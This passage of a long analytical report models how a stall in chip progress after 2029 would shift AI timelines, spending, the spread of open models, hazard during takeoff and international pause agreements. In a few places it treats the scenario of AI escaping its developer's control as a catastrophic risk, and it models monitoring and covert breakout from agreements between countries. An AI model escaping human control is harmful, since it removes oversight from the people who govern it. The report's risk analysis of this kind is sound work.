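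In a simplified calculation with *v* at 0.4, which is within Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% automation requires about 100,000 times as much effective compute. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, that takes 4.5 years. If compute stopped growing and software efficiency kept growing at the same rate, it would take a little over seven years. The real model would give a different answer, since automation speeds up software progress and a lack of compute slows it down.

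Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress is deliberately slowed or hits a wall. By a wall he means that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and developers find nothing new to spend their resources on. A chip stall would explain only part of this, so a writer who wants such AI to arrive in the 2040s also needs to explain the rest. Kwa built his model in about 15 hours and based its settings on educated guesses. He couldn't test it against past data because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

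### Older models based on a compute requirement

Earlier forecasters had no trend in AI's abilities to extend, so they used the human brain as a reference point. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated when computers would match the brain's operations per second, and both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the brain. AI Futures Project reports that her median date was 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

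In a model of this kind, the date is the first year in which

spending × price-performance × algorithmic gain ≥ required compute

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same parts but estimates the requirement differently. With its default settings, it gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

Slower hardware progress pushes the date back. Suppose the largest training run falls short of the requirement by a factor of a million in effective compute, and algorithms improve threefold a year. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, developers close the gap in about 5.5 years. If it grows 1.69-fold a year, they need about 8.5 years, and with no growth, they need about 12.6 years.

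When growth is slower, an error in the estimated requirement also shifts the date by more. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the estimate, the date moves by less than three years in the fastest of these cases and by more than six in the slowest. Slower growth also increases the effect of errors in the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder. A scenario with stalled chips should therefore have later dates and wider ranges around them.

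Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model builds on Cotra's work by adding the economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate equations for producing goods and services, for hardware research and for software research. Labour, capital and AI contribute to all three, so AI can help design better chips and the growing economy can pay for more of them. Across many runs with randomly drawn values for the uncertain settings, the median date for AGI is 2045. The median time from AI that could do 20% of the economy's thinking work to AI that could do all of it is 3.6 years.

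Davidson's preferred settings gave a date of 2040. AI Futures Project says that compute grew and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating the model to match moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

If a scenario ends Moore's law because of physical limits, a writer using Davidson's model should put a ceiling on hardware efficiency itself. Cutting the number of people working on chips would not be enough, because AI in the model could take over their research.

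### Choosing a model for a scenario without better chips

The model used for dates has to match the scenario's rule for algorithms. A writer who assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute can't take dates from the proportional rule, which assumes that their progress depends on compute. The table shows where each model fits and which input to change.

| Model | Progress in algorithms | Input to change when chips stall |
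|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | Tied to compute | Research compute, entered in operations |
| Cotra's model | Independent of the scenario's compute | Price-performance |
| Kwa's model | Depends on compute and labour | Yearly growth in compute |
| AI Futures Model | Can accelerate through better research taste | Developer's compute in each year |
| Full Takeoff Model | Depends on research by people and AI | Ceiling on hardware efficiency |

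The proportional rule is a sensible first step for most scenarios because a reader can check it with a pocket calculator. The writer can then run the same compute path through a model with research automation. If the two dates are close, the writer can rely on them. If they are ten years apart, the date depends mainly on whether AI can do research without more chips. The writer should treat that as a critical uncertainty and write a separate scenario for each answer.

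## A worked scenario in which Moore's law ends

### Three earlier attempts

In 2014 Vipul Naik wrote scenarios for computing over the next 10 to 15 years and treated the end of Moore's law "as we know it" as a predetermined element. He argued that transistors had stopped getting cheaper and that Dennard scaling had broken down years before. He left open whether engineers would find other ways to improve computers, whether demand for computing would keep growing, and how far better software could make up for slower hardware. In his first scenario, computing slows to the pace of other advanced industries, with performance growing 3% to 7% a year and doubling every 10 to 25 years. In his second, performance keeps doubling in under five years. In his third, which he considered unlikely, a new technology such as quantum computing succeeds, but people have to rebuild much of the world's software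 to use it.

The second scenario came true for AI chips, whose price-performance has doubled about every two years. Naik may have been right about transistor costs, but chip designers found other ways to improve their chips. He did better with the predictions that all his scenarios shared, which were that algorithms and parallel computing would matter more and that demand would come mainly from companies that process huge amounts of data. He asked readers which early signs would show what scenario they were in, but he proposed none.

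Naik also cites a grid of four scenarios from the consultancy McKinsey. In *Moore's law* (2013), Bauer, Veira and Weig asked whether smaller transistors would keep improving performance and whether they would keep cutting costs. If both improvements continued, the few companies that could afford new factories would dominate. If only costs kept falling, designers would look for performance in new chip architectures. If only performance kept rising, processor makers would stay at the leading edge while memory chips became a commodity. If both stopped, companies would sell much the same product, those that had fallen behind would catch up, and demand would weaken because new chips offered so little improvement.

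The McKinsey team thought the industry was heading for the scenario in which only performance improved, and that this could not last. Larger wafers, 450 mm across, and EUV machines, which print finer circuits with light of a very short wavelength, might lower costs again. If they did not, Moore's law would end altogether. The industry planned to have EUV by 2015 and the wafers by 2018. EUV came into use several years late and the wafers never did, but AI chips still improved. The prediction about memory was the least accurate, because memory is now the scarcest and most expensive part of an AI chip. The grid covers only gains from smaller transistors. Bauer and colleagues mention chip design and software as separate sources of improvement, and much of the later progress came from these.

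In 2023 the magazine Asterisk published an essay on how the end of Moore's law would affect AI. It gave two independent reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking around 2030. Heat would switch very small transistors on and off at random, and the light used to print circuits would reach its limits around 2029. If chips got no faster between 2030 and 2040, their peak speed would still have risen about a hundredfold since 2022. If designers stacked transistors in layers, it could rise about 100,000-fold by 2040.

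In the essay's most pessimistic scenario, memory bandwidth limits training. Bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while processing speed had grown 90,000-fold. If developers never let the time spent moving data more than double, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, so a model like GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the largest training run of 2024 had already used about 23 times as much compute as GPT-4. The essay did say that better software might loosen the limit. It also seems to have underestimated parallel computing. Every extra chip comes with its own memory, so a limit on one chip may not apply to a whole data centre.

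### Four cases

None of these scenarios says how much longer AI would take to reach a given level of ability. The proportional rule, under which the time horizon grows in proportion to research compute, gives a first estimate:

new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old compute growth) / ln(new compute growth)

Suppose a developer's spending on compute triples every year, chip price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, and the time horizon doubles every four months. Compute then grows 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold a year. If chips stop improving, compute grows only threefold a year, and the horizon takes 4 × ln 4.2 / ln 3 ≈ 5.2 months to double. The table repeats the calculation for slower spending growth, first with these round numbers and then with sourced ones.

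| Case | Round inputs (spending × chips) | Doubling time | Sourced inputs | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending boom, chips improve | 3 × 1.4 | 4 months | 3 × 1.49 | 4 months |
| Spending boom, chips stall | 3 × 1 | 5.2 months | 3 × 1 | 5.5 months |
| Spending slows, chips improve | 1.3 × 1.4 | 9.6 months | 1.1 × 1.49 | 12 months |
| Spending slows, chips stall | 1.3 × 1 | 21.9 months | 1.1 × 1 | 63 months |

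According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. The 1.49 is Epoch AI's rate for price-performance, and the 1.1 matches SemiAnalysis's forecast of world spending on accelerators from 2028 to 2030. OpenAI's history supports the first row. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 and that, with more efficient chips, its computing power grew about fourfold each year.

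The end of chip progress therefore slows the growth in compute a little during a spending boom and a great deal after it. With the sourced inputs, better chips supply about a quarter of that growth during the boom, measured in doublings, and about four-fifths once spending slows. The exact rate of chip progress matters less, since a stall during the boom lengthens the doubling time from 4 months to between 5.1 and 5.8 months anywhere in Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% a year.

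These spending figures include the compute that serves customers, but the rule concerns only research compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If a developer moves chips from research to serving customers to meet this demand, its research compute grows more slowly than its spending, which also slows the growth of the time horizon.

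### How long the boom can last

Developers can keep expanding their compute faster than chips improve if they take a larger share of the world's supply or if the world buys more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

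Total spending on AI chips and data centres may be about $1 trillion in 2027, close to 1% of world output. For compute to keep growing fourfold a year while price-performance improves by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, to about $19 trillion in 2030. If chips stop improving in 2027, spending would have to reach $64 trillion in 2030, more than half of the world's present output. Even $19 trillion would require AI to transform the economy within three years.

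A stall in chip improvement would slow AI progress least while spending is growing fastest, but a stall is unlikely then. TSMC has already planned its improvements up to 2029, and by then the fastest growth in spending will probably be over.

### Inputs for the dated scenario

The scenario below is an illustration. In every version, chips keep improving until the end of 2029 and then stall. The critical uncertainties are whether spending keeps growing and whether AI takes over most AI research before the stall. Versions 1 and 2 use these inputs:

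| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on real work, January 2027 | 2.5 hours | OpenAI's success rates on internal research tasks |
| Doubling time in 2027 | 4 months | Recent estimates by METR and AI Futures Project |
| Leading developer's compute spending in 2026 | $50 billion, tripling in 2027 | OpenAI's spending, as Epoch AI reports it |
| Spending growth from 2028, while the boom lasts | 50% a year | Electricity limit, explained below |
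| Spending growth after the boom | 10% a year in Version 1, none in Version 2 | SemiAnalysis for Version 1, an assumption for Version 2 |
| Price-performance | 49% a year to the end of 2029, then flat apart from a price cut | Epoch AI, TSMC's plans |
| Price cut after demand weakens | 60% over four years | Gap between Google's chip costs and Nvidia's prices |
| Life of a chip | 6 years | Assumption |

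The starting horizon is a slightly cautious estimate. OpenAI's success rates for October 2026 imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The improvement since March implies a doubling time of three to five months, so the horizon may well be longer than 2.5 hours by January. But the tasks come from AI research, and AI is probably better at that than at most other work.

Growth of about 70% a year, the rate at which the largest cloud companies have been raising their investment, would take the leading developer past the limit on electricity. OpenAI expects more than 10 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027. A developer that starts from 12 GW and expands by 70% a year needs 170 GW by the end of 2032, whereas the IEA projects only about 240 GW for all the world's data centres in 2030. At 50% growth, the developer needs about 90 GW, which is still a lot but more plausible.

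Because the proportional rule exaggerates the early effect of a sudden stall, the dates below come from a simplified form of the equations that Whitfill and colleagues use to derive it:

yearly gain in algorithms = constant × experiment compute

time horizon = constant × (training compute × algorithmic gain)^0.69

The exponent reproduces the four-month doubling time in 2027. If compute stops growing, algorithms improve by the same absolute amount each year, so the annual percentage improvement keeps shrinking.

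| Horizon on real work | Spending as in Version 1, chips improve | Version 1 | Spending as in Version 2, chips improve | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | August 2029 | August 2029 | August 2029 | August 2029 |
| One working year | Autumn 2031 | Autumn 2032 | Spring 2032 | Autumn 2032 |
| Ten working years | Early 2034 | 2037 | 2035 | About 2041 |

Comparing each version with the column to its left isolates the effect of Moore's law ending. This delays year-long projects by about a year or less and ten-year projects by three to six years.

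The dates in the last row depend heavily on the price cut. If Nvidia kept its prices high, AI would complete ten-year projects in 2043 in Version 1 and not before 2070 in Version 2. Whether chip prices fall therefore matters at least as much as the exact year chips stop improving.

### The common years, 2027 to 2029

In 2027 the leading developer spends $150 billion on compute. Memory remains scarce all year, and training runs stop getting longer once they reach about nine months. By December, AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 20 hours.

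Lenders become more cautious in 2028, and the developer's spending grows by only 50%, to $225 billion. TSMC starts production with its A14 process and begins making much larger packages. AI completes two-week projects at the end of the year and month-long ones in August 2029.

Also in 2029, TSMC introduces A13, a process that reduces chip area by only a few per cent. Engineers know that the next process will cost more per transistor. Few people outside the industry notice, because the chips on sale are still better value than the previous year's. In January 2030 Nvidia announces a processor that is twice as fast as its predecessor and costs twice as much.

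### Version 1: chips stall while spending grows

The announcement hardly slows anyone down. AI can now complete six- or seven-week projects, and customers pay enough for this to keep lenders interested. The leading developer raises its spending by 50% a year and buys more of the same chips. It signs eight-year leases instead of four-year ones, since no better chip will make the old ones obsolete. It also designs its own chips to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin.

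Without more efficient chips, every increase in compute needs a proportional increase in electricity. Developers build data centres near gas fields and dams and compete with towns and factories for power. The US government speeds up permits for power stations and transmission lines, while some states limit new data centres after household electricity bills go up.

Instead of building a new kind of factory every few years, TSMC copies its latest one. Construction gets faster because the builders have done it before. Samsung, Intel and China's chip makers get closer to TSMC each year because its technology has stopped advancing. US export controls gradually lose their effect, because they were designed to keep Chinese developers one or two chip generations behind and there are no new generations. In 2032 Washington begins to limit how many chipmaking machines and spare parts it lets China buy.

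AI completes year-long projects that autumn. By then the leading developer spends $1.1 trillion a year and uses about 90 GW. It can't find enough power or money to keep growing as fast, and from 2033 its spending rises by only 10% a year.

Demand is weaker and several companies offer equally good chips, so Nvidia cuts its prices by about a fifth a year until 2036. This gives developers one last large increase in compute. AI completes ten-year projects in 2037, and by the end of 2040 it can do work that would take one person about 20 years. The leading developer spends about $2.4 trillion that year, a little over 2% of the world's present output.

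The boom requires revenue to grow about as fast as spending, and revenue is now growing faster than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's yearly revenue, extrapolated from recent months, tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Neither finding is much evidence about 2032, when revenue would have to be more than 20 times as high to cover the developer's spending on compute alone.

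### Version 2: chips and spending both stall

In this version, buyers keep their old chips because the new ones are no better value. Investors, who had counted on AI getting cheaper to run every year, stop raising their spending in 2030, and two cloud companies cancel half-built data centres. The stall is a plausible cause of the fall in demand, so a writer doesn't need a separate one.

The number of chips in use keeps growing for years even if spending stays flat. At the end of 2029, the chips in use equal about 1.7 years of purchases at the latest rate, because most of them are new. If buyers keep ordering the same number each year and chips last six years, the total reaches six years of purchases, or 3.5 times as much, by the end of 2034. After that, new chips only replace worn-out ones. Epoch AI similarly does not expect a slowdown around 2029 to stop growth abruptly.

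Developers also save money by using their equipment for longer. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. Doubling their lifespan cuts the yearly cost of computing by about 30%, as long as repairs don't become much more expensive.

Chip prices start to fall in 2031. Nvidia loses its advantage, as Bauer and colleagues expected leading chip makers to do in their worst-case scenario, and several smaller designers merge or close. Makers of chip-printing machines suffer more. They sell few new models and depend on repairs and spare parts. By 2034 the same budget buys 2.5 times as many chips as in 2030, and AI companies in India, Brazil and the Gulf buy chips as good as those that companies in California buy.

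The large developers react by training fewer giant models and running many small experiments. Two of them merge to share a data centre. Because none of the developers can outspend the others, they guard their algorithms much more carefully, publish almost nothing and sue employees who leave for rivals.

Governments worry mainly about the chip industry. The US, Japan and the European Union pay to keep factories open, and each funds research into stacked transistors, optical computing and other replacements. Asterisk estimated that replacing transistors altogether could improve speed by five to a thousand times, but might never happen. In this version, none of the replacements reaches mass production by 2040.

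AI completes year-long projects in autumn 2032, about when it does in Version 1, because falling prices and the chips already on order make up for the missing growth in spending. The versions diverge later, as progress becomes hard to see from year to year after 2035 and AI completes ten-year projects in about 2041.

A weakness of both versions is that their equations leave out research done by AI, even when AI can carry out a year-long research project by itself. The later dates are believable only if a shortage of experiments holds research back.

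### Version 3: chips stall after AI does most AI research

Spending and chips follow the same path until the end of 2029, but AI becomes good at AI research much sooner. In January 2029, the median forecast Halstead gave in August 2026, a developer has an Automated Coder, which can do all of the developer's programming. Within months, AI is also choosing most of the experiments.

To date what follows, a writer needs a model that counts AI's contribution to research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a simple one:

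pace of progress = research productivity of AI × (research compute)^½

Under this rule, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. But AI becomes more productive as it improves. The model assumes that research on the same compute becomes ten times as fast between the Automated Coder and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Suppose reaching this top-expert level would take five years if research continued at its January 2029 pace. If productivity rises steadily to ten times its starting value, getting there takes about 23 months on a fixed number of chips. If compute also grows during 2029 as it does in the other versions, AI has covered only about 36% of the distance to that level by the time chips stall. But research is then about three and a half times as fast as a year earlier, and it keeps speeding up as AI improves.

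| What happens in January 2030 | AI reaches top-expert level |
|---|---|
| Chips and spending keep growing | Early June 2030 |
| Chips stall, spending keeps growing | About a week later |
| Compute stops growing completely | About two weeks later |

The stall comes too late to matter. If the five years were ten, the stall would delay the result by about two months, and a complete stop in compute would delay it by about five months. This conclusion depends on the assumption that AI labour can largely replace experiments. Version 1 or 2 is a better fit for someone who thinks experiments are the bottleneck.

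During 2029 the developer has to decide how to divide its chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* splits compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Raising the share for capability research from a quarter to a half speeds that research up by about 40%, so the developer raises its prices and limits heavy users, many of whom leave for rivals. Some employees object that safety research gets too little compute.

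By the summer of 2030 the developer has better algorithms than anyone else and several million chips to run them on, so it doesn't need to wait for a new data centre. This is a hardware overhang. Chips owned by others also become more valuable, because anyone who obtains the new algorithms can run them on existing chips at once. The US government puts guards at the largest sites and asks for a list of every big cluster in the country. China does the same, and each government tries to find out what the other has.

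AI then starts work on chips. It can redesign circuits for existing factories within months, and the first of these chips go on sale in 2032. Judging by the transistor counts of current chips, specialised circuits may still gain a factor of ten. If so, price-performance rises quickly for a few years. Replacing the transistor takes longer, because a new process normally takes five to seven years and AI can shorten the design work more easily than the construction and testing. In this version, factories with a new technology open in 2035, and chips improve rapidly again until the end of the decade.

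The end of Moore's law is then a pause of a few years. Dates after 2030 are much less reliable here than in the other versions, since nobody knows how quickly AI of this kind could build things. A writer could reasonably stop the story in 2031.

### Signposts

Price-performance jumps whenever a new generation of chips goes on sale, so a writer should conclude that chips have stalled only after about two years without improvement, including the first year of a new generation. In this scenario, that would be at the end of 2031.

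Software improvements can also hide a stall in hardware from users. According to Epoch AI's figures, better use of chips multiplied the world's capacity to run AI agents by about 1.8 in the year to November 2026, on top of the growth in computing capacity. The price of running an agent could therefore keep falling for a while after chips stopped improving, which makes it a poor measure of chip progress.

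The following signs would separate the three versions.

| Signpost | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer's compute spending, 2030 to 2032 | Up about 50% a year | Flat | Up, mostly for research |
| Rent for chips that are three or four years old | Steady or rising | Falling from 2031 | Rising sharply in 2030 |
| Developers' revenue | Grows as fast as spending | Disappoints investors by 2030 | Falls behind as developers ration access |
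| Chip makers' plans | Copies of existing factories | Closures and mergers | New designs every few months |
| Progress at a developer whose compute is flat | Slows within two years | Slows within two years | Speeds up |

Chip rents are already worth watching. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which fits a boom that makes even old chips scarce. The last row can give the earliest warning of Version 3, possibly in 2028, because a developer that runs short of money or chips would show whether AI researchers can make progress without more of either.

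## What slower hardware does to the timing of risks and social change

Frontier consequences of AI require systems more capable than any that exist today. They include loss of human control, new kinds of weapons and the full automation of AI research. Diffusion consequences, such as job losses, mass persuasion and attacks that use downloaded models, follow when more people use existing capabilities. If chips stop improving, frontier consequences are generally delayed more than diffusion consequences, because the leading developer needs more effective compute than anyone has used before, while everyone else can copy what has already been done.

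### What waits for the frontier

How long slower hardware delays a harm depends on how capable an AI has to be to cause it. In the worked scenario, a chip stall in 2030 delays AI that can do year-long projects by about a year or less, and AI that can do ten-year projects by three to six years. If the AI of 2029, which can do month-long projects, is already able to escape its developer's control, the stall comes too late to delay that risk.

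A shortage of chips or electricity can also delay a capability that software already allows. For illustration, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that physical compute grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. Developers with only enough compute for AGI would then wait about 18 years for superintelligence, while those with ten times that much would wait about nine. The factor of 100 already allows for better algorithms, so a writer who expects faster algorithmic progress should use a smaller factor.

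### How existing capabilities spread

Suppose a small group can afford a thousandth of the compute behind today's best model, and its budget never grows. It can match that model once the combined gains from chips and algorithms reach 1,000-fold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, this takes 4.6 years when chips improve by 49% a year, and 6.3 years if chips stop improving. Followers who copy from the leader catch up sooner. If the compute they need falls 30-fold a year, in line with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate, a halt in chip progress lengthens the wait only from 1.8 years to 2.0.

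Open-weight models spread faster still, because anyone can download them. What matters for misuse is how far they lag behind the best closed models. *Agreements Have a Clock* has an equation for a country that follows a leader, and it fits open-model developers too. The follower does some research of its own and also copies a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If both sides keep a steady pace, the gap settles at

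gap = (leader's pace − follower's own pace) / share of the gap copied each month

Suppose the follower's own research runs at 15% of the leader's pace and it closes 10% of the gap each month by copying. It then stays 8.5 months behind. If a chip stall halves the pace of both developers' research while copying continues as before, the lag is still 8.5 months, but the leader makes half as much progress in that time. Open models would therefore come closer to the best closed ones. But copying also takes chips. If it slowed by half as well, the lag would double to 17 months and the gap in capability would be the same as before the stall.

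### Dearer inference

A chip stall also slows the spread of AI by keeping trained models expensive to run. Suppose an AI agent costs ten times as much as a worker for the same task. Suppose also that better software lets the same chips run 1.8 times as many agents each year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest it did in the year to November 2026. The agent then becomes as cheap as the worker in 2.3 years if chips also improve by 49% a year, and in 3.9 years if chips don't improve.

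The delay matters most for uses that need a lot of computation and bring in little money, such as replacing low-paid workers. The price will matter little to a criminal who needs an AI for one valuable attack. Persuasion is in between, because a short message costs little but a long personal conversation with every voter in a country would cost a great deal.

Slow adoption can in turn delay developments at the frontier of AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if progress still depends on more compute, even minor obstacles to using AI will slow developers' revenue and further growth.

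### Whether more time makes AI safer

The simplest argument for delay is that it gives safety researchers, governments and defenders more time. Software companies can fix weaknesses before attackers have better tools, and governments can pass laws and train inspectors. The value of extra time for safety research depends on how much that research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around this unknown.

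The model covers the takeoff period, from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, and uses the same rule for the pace of research as Version 3 of the worked scenario. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed the developer gives 50% of it to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The chance per month of a catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of control, is

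monthly hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e⁻ˢ

*h* is the danger of operating the current model for a month and *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Both rise with capability. *s* is the stock of safety knowledge, which protects against every later model. It grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the usual learning therefore needs no dedicated compute. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

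Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by AI Futures Project, and they are judgements rather than measurements. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. Strict regulation, which the model represents as a 12-month pause at the start, cuts this to 40%. Both figures fit only if a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower medians of 5% to 10%, though these are for AI risk in general, not this 18-month period.

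In the paper's example, a regulator promises to limit both monthly risk and delay: the hazard may never exceed 0.049 a month, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so it has to halve 5.8 times. Even with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The developer has at most 30 months, so no rule can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

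Under one policy, the developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

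### The same model with slower compute

This policy works less well when compute grows slowly. The developer needs a quarter of its compute to repeat its original path if compute doubles every 12 months, and half if compute doesn't grow, which leaves less for safety. The effect is modest because safety research in the model has diminishing returns. In a version of the model where all the danger comes from operating models, the productivity that the policy requires rises from 68% of the assumed value to 77% when compute doesn't grow.

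Gan keeps the takeoff at 18 months in this comparison, but slower growth in compute would also slow the takeoff. The table shows roughly what the equations give if that growth slows at the start of the takeoff and the developer keeps its usual shares. The last column assumes that safety research achieves nothing, with the hazards rescaled so that the fastest case still has a 75% risk.

| Compute | Length of takeoff | Risk if safety research works as assumed | Risk if it does nothing |
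|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22 months | 71% | 81% |
| Does not grow | 32 months | 63% | 91% |

Slower hardware can therefore make AI safer or more dangerous. The developer learns more before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer operating dangerous models. If compute doesn't grow, the two effects cancel out when safety research is about 60% as productive as assumed. The case for delay would be weaker if safety research depended on the amount of compute it gets rather than its share of the total, because a chip stall would then slow safety research too.

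The model also assumes that early safety knowledge still works on later AI systems. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of the takeoff and stronger systems make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the first day to the tenth month. Nobody can schedule a chip stall this precisely. A stall before the takeoff gives researchers time to study weak systems, but they may learn little from this about strong ones.

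### Rivals and the agreement clock

A chip stall also lets more developers reach the frontier. As in the worked scenario, export controls lose their effect and China has time to build chips as good as anyone's. In the meantime, the controls may not slow its progress on algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) compares past innovations with possible caps on compute and concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. Caps might slow it if they were set at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train the best models of 2025.

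Delay has an advantage here if it affects everyone, because a rival can keep racing when only the leading country slows down. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, because the rival catches up while both have very capable AI. A chip stall slows both countries, so it may avoid this problem.

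The paper's main subject is whether two countries could agree to pause. Each must have time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. For a rival with steady research of its own,

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that the rival copies each month, and *u* is the ratio of the rival's copying to its own research when the leader stops. In the calibration, the rival is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows.

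Inspections deter cheating if they are likely enough to find it in time. With *C* for a country's payoff from cooperating, *B* from a successful breakout and *R* from an open race, an agreement is possible if

ln[(*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / response time ≤ (*C* − *R*) / cost of monitoring

The left side is the number of findings a month needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most a country will pay for. Both countries must meet the condition. *Agreements Have a Clock* sets the payoffs at 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 and the cost at 27, without claiming any evidence for them. With these values, each country needs at least 6.9 months to respond.

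Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. The rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. It drops below the necessary 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on neither country will pay for enough monitoring. The agreement lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if it costs twice as much.

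Slower hardware gives such an agreement more time. If compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six, the agreement would end at about month 42 by the same equations, after the planned 36-month pause is over. If two countries have equal compute and capability, and a breakout succeeds if it gains a year's normal progress, the end moves from month 12.4 to about month 22.

However, a chip stall also makes the two countries more alike. A rival that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. Even if compute stopped growing, catching up would take six months, less than the 6.9 the agreement requires. A scenario in which China catches up in chips before signing a deal therefore needs cheaper monitoring as well as slower hardware. At half the assumed monitoring cost, 3.4 months would be enough, and with no growth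 in compute the agreement would have no end date as long as the payoffs stayed the same.

Better algorithms make AI training harder to monitor even if chips don't improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as algorithms improve, limits based on training compute become less effective and governments have to watch smaller clusters. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips today. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same run will take about 410 of today's chips in five years. If chips also become 41% faster each year, about 75 new ones will be enough. Inspectors would have an easier job if chips stopped improving, but 410 chips are still easy to hide.

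### Hardware overhang

Delay could also make a later breakthrough more sudden. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) consider a common argument that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg explains why the outcome depends on what is limiting AI progress.

If hardware is the limiting factor, the first human-level AI will appear when researchers have barely enough computing power to run it. They will have little left for more copies, and further progress can be only about as fast as hardware growth. If software is the limiting factor, hardware will have kept improving while researchers looked for the missing idea. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies or much faster ones. This spare computing power is called a hardware overhang. Sandberg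 concludes that human-level AI could come early and gradually or late and suddenly, but that it is hard to argue that it will come late and gradually.

He thought software was probably the harder part. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally large improvement in AI. More researchers might not help much either, since 10,000 people probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten. This argument applies less well to modern AI, because its progress has depended heavily on compute.

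Even an AI limited by hardware can leave an overhang today, because training takes far more compute than running one copy. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so chips that trained a model on 100 trillion tokens could generate up to 300 trillion in the same time. If an AI worker used 100 million tokens a year, that would be three million years of work. Slow memory would reduce this number, but the developer could still run far more than a few copies.

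A chip stall makes the overhang smaller. Suppose the missing algorithm arrives ten years after the hardware for it becomes affordable, and spending grows by 10% a year. If chips improve by 49% a year, a developer's annual budget then buys about 140 times as much compute as at the start. If chips stall and their price falls once by 60%, it buys only about 6.5 times as much. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to delays caused by software or an international pause than to the end of Moore's law. Sandberg mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution, though he doubts anyone would want to.

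The overhang would still matter if the new algorithm arrived suddenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests this could happen if AI that is good only at narrow research tasks discovered a way to learn from far less data and keep learning while in use. That discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Chips that had been answering customers' questions could then run the new system.

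A pause can lower risk even if progress is faster afterwards. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because compute grows during the pause and the developer later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the current AI is already too dangerous to keep running. If compute doesn't grow, every pause without useful safety research raises the risk. These results assume that moving to a stronger AI is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, the compute built up during a pause does more harm.

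### Wages and jobs

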